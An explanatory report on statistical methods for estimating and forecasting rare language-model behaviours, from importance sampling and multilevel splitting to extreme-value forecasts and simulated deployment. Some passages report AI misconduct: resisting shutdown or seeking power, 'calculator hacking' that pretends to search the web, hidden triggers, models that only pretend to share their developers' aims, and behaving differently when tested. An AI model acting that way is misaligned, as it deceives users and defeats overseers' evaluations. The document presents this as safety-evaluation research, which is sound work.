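A behaviour can also be rare because few prompts trigger it. With exact greedy decoding, each prompt triggers the behaviour either every time or never, but the rate across prompts can still be one in a billion. The evaluator then has to find rare prompts instead of rare answers to a known prompt.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a small version of this problem. They fed random token sequences, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code, to models with one, two or four layers to estimate how often a given token would be the model's most probable next token. For each of eight kinds of input, they picked 256 target tokens with rates between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>, which they had measured with 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. They allowed each estimation method only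 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would average less than one hit per target token.

Two of the four methods used importance sampling over inputs. They more often sampled input tokens that raised the target's score, then weighted each input by its original probability divided by its probability under the new distribution. One method adjusted each position separately and did better on the smaller models. The other moved from input to input by changing one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together. It did better on the larger models.

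The other two methods extrapolated from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on ordinary inputs. The simpler one recorded how far the target's score fell short of the highest score and fitted a bell curve to the gaps. If the average gap is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, the gap has to fall five standard deviations below its average for the target to reach the highest score, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. This estimate is very sensitive to the fit, since a standard deviation of 2.2 would make the probability nearly ten times higher.

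The more complex method splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial cases to search for the target. The estimate is right only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

Importance sampling performed best, followed by recombining activations. The bell-curve method did hardly better than guessing the same rate for every token.

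Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it doesn't have to find an input that triggers the behaviour. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular result, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the bits as random gives a probability of 2<sup>−256</sup>. A language model that misbehaved only on a trigger that was equally hard to find would present the same difficulty.

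The test was far simpler than real use. Its input tokens were independent of each other, and the behaviour was a single output token, which a developer could just block.

### Multilevel splitting

A re-evaluation from July 2026 used the same test and came to a different ranking. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, added a method based on multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It needs a score for how close a sample is to showing the behaviour. A typical version works as follows:

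1. Draw 1,000 samples from the original distribution and score them.
2. Set a threshold that the top 10% reach, and discard the other 900.
3. Copy the 100 survivors to get back to 1,000 samples. Then change the copies in small random steps that follow the original distribution, rejecting any step that takes a copy back below the threshold.
4. Score the new samples and raise the threshold to the level that the top 10% of them reach. Continue until at least 10% of the samples show the behaviour itself.

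The random steps matter because identical copies would add no information. After them, the samples approximate what plain sampling would have found above the threshold. With *S* for the score, *L*<sub>1</sub> to *L<sub>K</sub>* for the thresholds and *L<sub>K</sub>* as the point at which the behaviour occurs, the rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(S \ge L_K) = P(S \ge L_1) \times \prod_{k=2}^{K} P(S \ge L_k \mid S \ge L_{k-1})$$

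A rate of 10<sup>−8</sup> is the product of eight factors of 0.1. If the first level uses 1,000 samples and each later level adds 900 new samples to the 100 survivors, the method needs 7,300 samples. If the samples were independent, the relative standard error would be about 27%. Plain sampling would need about 1.4 billion runs to match that precision. In practice the error is larger, because copies of the same survivor remain similar.

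Parulekar and Liu apply the steps to activations just before the model's final layer instead of to text. Their score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the event occurs when the score passes zero. Activations are much easier to change slightly than text is. But the method draws the changes from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so it may find activations that no actual input would produce.

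The two papers' rankings differ partly because they score errors differently. For a true rate *p* and an estimate *e*, Wu and Hilton used

$$\frac{p}{e} - \ln\frac{p}{e} - 1$$

The loss is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Importance sampling over inputs often found no triggering input and so gave an estimate of zero. To deal with zeros, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known true rates. Parulekar and Liu object that an evaluator wouldn't have those rates in practice. Their own measure stays finite when the estimate is zero and has a setting for how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

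When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, splitting had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombining method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the recombining method did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu suggest choosing the method according to the use. Auditors looking for catastrophic failures may prefer estimates that err on the high side, while in other uses too many false alarms could be a problem.

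The reference rates were also noisy at the low end. At a rate of 10<sup>−9</sup>, a sample of 2<sup>32</sup> inputs contains only about four hits, so the reference rate has a relative standard error of about 48%. This noise was small compared with the methods' own errors, but it affects comparisons on the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as evidence about risk, not as guaranteed bounds.

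### Models behind an interface

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) applies splitting to models available only through prompts and responses. It studies responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that repeat themselves almost endlessly, both of which waste computing power. Response length is a natural score for splitting, because a 5,000-token response is closer to 20,000 tokens than a 500-token one.

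Splitting also requires a way to make small changes to a prompt. The researchers draw 200 random numbers, use them to pick 40 points in the embedding space of a small open model, and take the token nearest to each point. Changing the numbers slightly usually gives a similar prompt. This procedure also defines an exact probability for each prompt, although the prompts aren't meant to resemble those of real users.

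For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the top 10% of the first 1,000 responses had at least 878 tokens. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000. The estimated rate of 20,000-token responses is therefore 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 calls, and plain sampling with the same number of calls would have found about one such response. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, from 1,900 calls. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that hit the limit, hidden reasoning used all the tokens, so the user would have seen nothing.

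These two models ran at their providers' default settings, so their rates reflect randomness in both prompts and responses. The ten open-weight models used greedy decoding, so their rates reflect randomness only in the prompts. One small model supplied the prompts for all ten, and their rates of overlong responses ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

The source of the prompts could greatly affect the result. Nemotron Nano 9B produced overlong responses to 54.5% of prompts built from its own embeddings and to 0.9% of those built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore use the rates to compare models on the same prompts rather than to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

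They also compared splitting with plain sampling in four settings. In all four, the average of five splitting runs fell within the plain-sampling interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates in these comparisons, and they warn that ties, such as many responses of identical length, can bias the estimate.

### Access and validation

| Method | What varies | Access needed | Other requirement | Reference for the true rate |
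|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Weights | Altered copy that often shows the behaviour | 10,000 plain samples per prompt |
| Importance sampling, Yang and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Weights | Altered copy made for the event | Mostly separate calculation from token probabilities, down to 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| Importance sampling, Wu and Hilton | Prompts | Weights | Exact probability of each prompt | 4.3 billion plain samples |
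| Splitting, Parulekar and Liu | Prompts | Activations and final layer | Distribution fitted to the activations | The same 4.3 billion samples |
| Splitting, Eshra and colleagues | Prompts | Prompts and responses only | Score with intermediate values | Plain sampling in four settings |

Importance sampling over answers can sometimes be done without the original model's weights. An evaluator needs the weights to make an altered copy, but with a proposal from another source, they would need only the original's token probabilities for the text drawn. Angell and colleagues suggest developing such proposals. Few companies provide even these probabilities for their leading models, and without them, evaluators are left with splitting or plain sampling.

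Splitting depends on a score that separates runs closer to the behaviour from the rest. If the score only records whether an agent has deleted a database, nearly every run scores zero, and there is no meaningful top 10% to select. An evaluator could score partial progress, such as obtaining the permissions needed for the deletion, but would miss deletions that happen in some other way.

When a behaviour's rate is unknown, an evaluator can first try the method on similar but more common behaviours, whose rates plain sampling can estimate well. Success on these is encouraging, but the weights may be less even, or the score less informative, for the rarer behaviour. The evaluator can also repeat the estimate with a different proposal. If the two estimates differ greatly, at least one is unreliable, but they could also agree because both proposals miss the same outputs.

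Plain runs of the original model can show that an estimate is too low. If importance sampling gives a rate of 1 in a million, 10,000 plain runs have only a 1% chance of containing a case, so a single confirmed one is strong evidence that the true rate is higher. Showing that the estimate is too high takes many more runs, because excluding a rate of 1 in a million requires about 3 million runs without a case.

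## Forecasting deployment from an evaluation, and what sampling cannot guarantee

A company might test a model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. Even if the test prompts are a fair sample of what users send, some deployment prompts will be riskier than any in the test. Evaluators can estimate how often the model will fail on those prompts by extrapolating from the failure rates of the riskiest test prompts. This works only if deployment differs from the test in size alone, and it usually differs in other ways too.

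### Small rates over many queries

If every query has the same rate *p*, the chance of at least one occurrence in *n* independent queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, as for repeated runs on one prompt, and the expected number is *np*. A rate of one in a million over a million queries gives one expected occurrence and a 63% chance of at least one. Over three million queries the chance is 95%, and a service with a billion queries a day would see about 1,000 occurrences daily. The expected number and the probability are close only when *np* is well below 1. (A footnote by Angell and colleagues treats them as equal in the one-in-a-million example, which overstates the probability.)

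In real use, the rate differs from prompt to prompt. If the model answers *n* prompts once each, and prompt *i* has rate *p<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of at least one occurrence is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The expected number of occurrences is the sum of the prompts' rates, so a few prompts with high rates can account for nearly all of it. Suppose that out of a million prompts, ten have a rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of one in a billion. The ten prompts contribute 1 expected occurrence, and the rest together contribute 0.001. A random test of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including any of the ten. If it misses them, the measured average rate will be about a thousand times too low, even if every test prompt's rate is measured perfectly.

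### Three measures of deployment risk

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for forecasting these high rates. It assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The method uses *Q*(*n*), the rate that a share 1/*n* of prompts meet or exceed. For example, the top 0.1% of prompts have rates of at least *Q*(1,000).

The worst-query risk is the highest per-prompt rate among *n* deployment prompts, and its forecast is *Q*(*n*). It matters most when an attacker can try many prompts and reuse the best one. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts with a rate above some threshold, such as 50%. If *Q*(*n*′) equals the threshold, the behaviour frequency is 1/*n*′. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one occurrence when the model answers each of *n* prompts once, as in the product formula above. It is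 the natural measure when a single failure would be catastrophic, and it can be high even if every individual rate is tiny, as in the one-in-a-million example.

If some test prompts have rates above the threshold, an evaluator can make a forecast without extrapolating. Suppose 3 of 1,000 test prompts have a rate above 1%. The estimated chance that 500 new prompts include at least one such prompt is 1 − 0.997<sup>500</sup>, or about 78%. Angell and colleagues tried this on their 7,725 reworded harmful requests, using 30% as the test set, and their predictions for the other 70% were close. This was an easy case, because the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the test set, and rewordings of the same request could appear in both.

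When no test prompt exceeds the threshold, this method gives a probability of zero for any number of new prompts, so the evaluator has to extrapolate.

### Extrapolating from the ten highest rates

Jones and colleagues make the forecast in five steps, using natural logarithms throughout:

1. Measure the rate *p<sub>i</sub>* for each of *m* test prompts.
2. Convert each rate to a score, ψ<sub>*i*</sub> = −log(−log *p<sub>i</sub>*).
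3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival probability *S* of each, which is the share of all prompts that score higher. For the *i*-th highest score, the estimate is *i*/(*m* + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, to these ten points by least squares.
5. Extend the line to a survival probability of 1/*n*, read off the score and convert it back to a rate.

The paper doesn't give the formula in step 3. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, inferred it from one of the paper's graphs when they tested the method.

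The score rises with the rate, from −2.63 at a rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> to −2.22 at 10<sup>−4</sup> and 0.37 at 50%. Any extrapolated score, however high, converts back to a rate below 1.

The formula for step 5 follows from the definition of *Q*. Write *Q*<sub>ψ</sub>(*n*) for the score that a share 1/*n* of prompts reach. Its survival probability is 1/*n*, so the fitted line gives the paper's equation 4:

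$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b$$

The left side equals −log *n*. Subtracting *b* and dividing by *a* gives

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

The paper's equation 5 has log *n* − *b*, which doesn't follow from equation 4. Schwarzer and Niekum give log *n* + *b* instead. The slope *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer, so the forecast rises with *n*.

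Suppose the top 1% of prompts reach a rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the top 0.1% reach 10<sup>−4</sup>. The line through these two points has slope *a* = −5.68 and intercept *b* = −19.52. For *n* = 100,000, log *n* is 11.51, so the forecast score is −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68), or −1.41. This converts to a rate of about 1.7%. With the sign as printed in equation 5, the forecast rate would be 99.6%.

On this line, you can get the same result more quickly by multiplying log *p* by 2/3 for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, then to −2.67 and −1.78.

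| Share of prompts | Rate they reach | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10<sup>−6</sup> | Measured |
| Top 0.1% | 10<sup>−4</sup> | Measured |
| Top 0.01% | 0.2% | Forecast |
| Top 0.001% | 1.7% | Forecast |
| Top 0.0001% | 6.5% | Forecast |

The same line gives the other two measures. About one in 2.4 billion prompts would have a rate above 50%. If all prompts follow the line, the average rate is about 1.3 in a million, so a million queries would probably produce at least one occurrence. More than 90% of that average comes from the top 0.1% of prompts. A test that ran 1,000 prompts once each would have about a 0.1% chance of showing the behaviour.

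The straight line has some support in extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the survival probability is close to linear at high values. Jones and colleagues offer an intuition, but no proof, for expecting this type. A model's prediction error falls in a regular way with longer training, and searching through more prompts is also a kind of optimisation.

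The theory doesn't guarantee a straight line over the range an evaluator needs. For example, the highest of many normally distributed scores approaches a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of a normal survival probability curves downward. Evaluators therefore need to test by experiment whether the line is straight enough for a given model and behaviour.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For each chemical or agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts. For most of these tests, the rate was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate from token probabilities without sampling. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of a keyword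 in that sentence, given the words before it.

They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For comparison, they used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

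| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned answers | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned answers | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The forecasts of worst-query risk for the harmful sentence were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these rates were very small, so even a large relative error changed the forecast probability only slightly. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude.

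The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Even a perfect forecast of *Q*(*n*) would be below the highest rate about 63% of the time, because each of *n* prompts has a 1/*n* chance of exceeding *Q*(*n*). Measured against that 63%, the line leans further towards overestimates than it does against the 50% that Jones and colleagues expect from an unbiased method. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this lean to step 3, which on average treats the highest scores as more common than they are. A moderate overestimate is usually the less harmful error in a safety test, but Jones and colleagues found that the overestimate grew with the length of the forecast.

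A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harmful answers in general. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled 100 answers per prompt, or 500 when harmful answers were very rare, and counted those that contained a keyword. For up to 10,000 deployment prompts, the forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Reusing the highest rate in the test set gave an average error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. When the highest rate was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in deployment, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three times out of four.

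Estimating the rates by sampling adds error that exact probabilities don't have. Suppose all 1,000 test prompts have a true rate of 1%, and the evaluator samples 100 answers to each. The highest observed rate will almost always be 5% or more by luck. A line through the ten highest observed rates would then predict even higher rates in deployment, although no prompt has a true rate that high. Running the top prompts again with fresh samples would correct this. Jones and colleagues also suggest saving computation by sampling less from prompts that are unlikely to be among the top ten.

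The experiment on misaligned actions used ordinary instructions instead of attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before users arrive, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. With these prompts in place, it then answered multiple-choice questions about, for example, whether it would resist a temporary shutdown or seek more power. The forecasts were again better than the log-normal ones on individual questions, but the two methods did about equally well on worst-query risk averaged over groups of ten questions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not match what a model would do in a more open-ended situation.

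They also used the forecasts to plan a search for attacks. An evaluator with a fixed budget could generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Over 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast gave the better one 79% of the time.

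All these deployments were simulations, at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six powers of ten, twice as many as Jones and colleagues tested, though they argue that reaching billions of prompts takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. Each forecast uses ten points and has no uncertainty range. The researchers also kept the prompt distribution the same in test and deployment and didn't study attackers who adapt.

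### Prompts that the test set lacks

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For prompts marked as toxic, they calculated the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest rate was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. An evaluator therefore can't assume that any error in the forecast will be an overestimate.

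The forecast error has several sources. One is noise, because the highest scores vary from one test set to another. Another is curvature, which makes the forecast too low when rates rise faster than the line predicts. A third is that the test set may, by chance, contain no prompts of some risky kind. If such prompts make up one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none, but a million deployment prompts will include about 100. When the test set contains none, its ten highest scores describe only the other kinds of prompt.

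More prompts reduce all three errors, though the curvature may shrink slowly. More runs on the same prompts only make the measured rates more precise. An evaluator needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of a kind that makes up one in 10,000 prompts.

As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest scores lie closer to a straight line, while discouraging changes that make it riskier. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it about threefold. Training on a risk score can also make the score misleading, for example if the model learns to reveal the password too late in its reply for the score to register it. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from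 each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained version in none.

### When deployment prompts differ from test prompts

More samples from the test distribution give a more precise estimate of the failure rate on test prompts, but the rate in deployment can differ if users send other kinds of prompts. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of test prompts, and 1% of deployment prompts are of a new kind on which it fails half the time. The overall failure rate in deployment is then about 0.6%, and a test a hundred times larger would still give about 0.1%.

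The evaluator can still give a bound by assuming a limit on how much the prompts in deployment differ from those in the test. If no prompt is more than ten times as likely in deployment as in the test, the overall rate in deployment is at most ten times the test rate. After 3,000 clean runs on separately drawn prompts, the rule of three bounds the test rate at 0.1%, so the deployment rate is at most 1%. The test can't check this assumption for kinds of prompts it doesn't contain. Forecasts of the worst case are even more sensitive to differences between test and deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures, yet their highest scores can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough.

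The most direct remedy is to use prompts from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. A grader then counts instances of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about tool use. After release, OpenAI applies the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

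According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across several versions of GPT-5. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more useful for large changes, giving the better estimate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

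Changes in the prompts caused only modest errors in this case. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's responses to conversations from the previous model's deployment with its responses to conversations from its own, and the rates differed by a factor of at most about 2.5. But both sets came from ChatGPT within a few months of each other, and a new product or tool could change what users ask far more. Older conversations produced less accurate forecasts. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 had an average error factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent conversations.

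Sample size still limits what an evaluation can detect when it uses real prompts. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### When the model, settings or scaffold change

An estimate applies to one policy. If the company updates the weights, changes the system prompt or gives the model a new tool, more samples from the old version won't show what the new one will do. The evaluator can find out by sampling the new version, provided they run it as the company will.

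This was the larger problem in the OpenAI study. When Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, some rates still differed greatly from those in real use, although the weights and conversations were the same. They suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and the software that served real users. Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2.

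Agents are harder to test realistically because their tools depend on files and websites that keep changing, and because an untested agent could do real damage. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools and gave it access to a copy of the code, records of earlier tool calls and read-only network services. They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked this access. Sampling more runs is worthwhile when they are this realistic.

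Monitoring after release avoids the mismatch because it measures the deployed policy on real prompts. It also covers far more runs than any test. At 100 million conversations a day, a behaviour with a rate of one in ten million would appear about ten times a day, although the grader may also raise many false alarms when the behaviour is this rare. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts during deployment to estimate how much longer it can continue at low risk. But monitoring finds failures only after they happen, so it is a poor safeguard against a behaviour that must never occur. Releasing the model to a small share of users first limits the damage while the company collects evidence.

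### When users adapt and retry

The forecasts treat deployment prompts as independent draws, but people who want a harmful answer learn from each attempt. In the worked example, the prompt with a 1.7% rate adds 0.017 expected harmful answers if one person sends it once. If that person sends it 100 times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 81%. If the prompt spreads online and people send it 10,000 times, the model will give about 170 harmful answers. The original forecast of aggregate risk includes none of these repeats.

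Attackers can also rewrite a prompt after each refusal, and earlier experiments found that rewording alone could change a rate by several orders of magnitude. More samples of ordinary prompts, or of prompts that attackers wrote without seeing the model's replies, don't measure this risk. An evaluator can sample whole attacks and count each as one trial, but the result applies only to attackers with similar skills, tools and time.

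Monitoring can reveal when an account keeps retrying a request or when many accounts send nearly the same prompt. The company can then block the prompt or retrain the model. Either change creates a new policy that needs its own test, and attackers will adapt to the new policy too.

### Hidden triggers and signs of a test

Some behaviours may depend on an input that nobody will think to test, such as a particular string of characters. Testing more random prompts helps only if the trigger is common enough to appear among them. For rarer triggers, evidence from the model's internals, such as Wu and Hilton's extrapolation from activations, might help. The Alignment Research Center published their work, and its *Low probability estimation in language models* describes such estimates as a potential way to reduce worst-case behaviour, including that of a model that only pretends to share its developers'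 aims. These methods can't yet support a guarantee about a deployed system.

A model may also behave differently when its context contains signs of a test. More samples from recognisable tests don't help with this, but prompts from real use, monitoring after release and evidence from the model's internals might. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, and it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.
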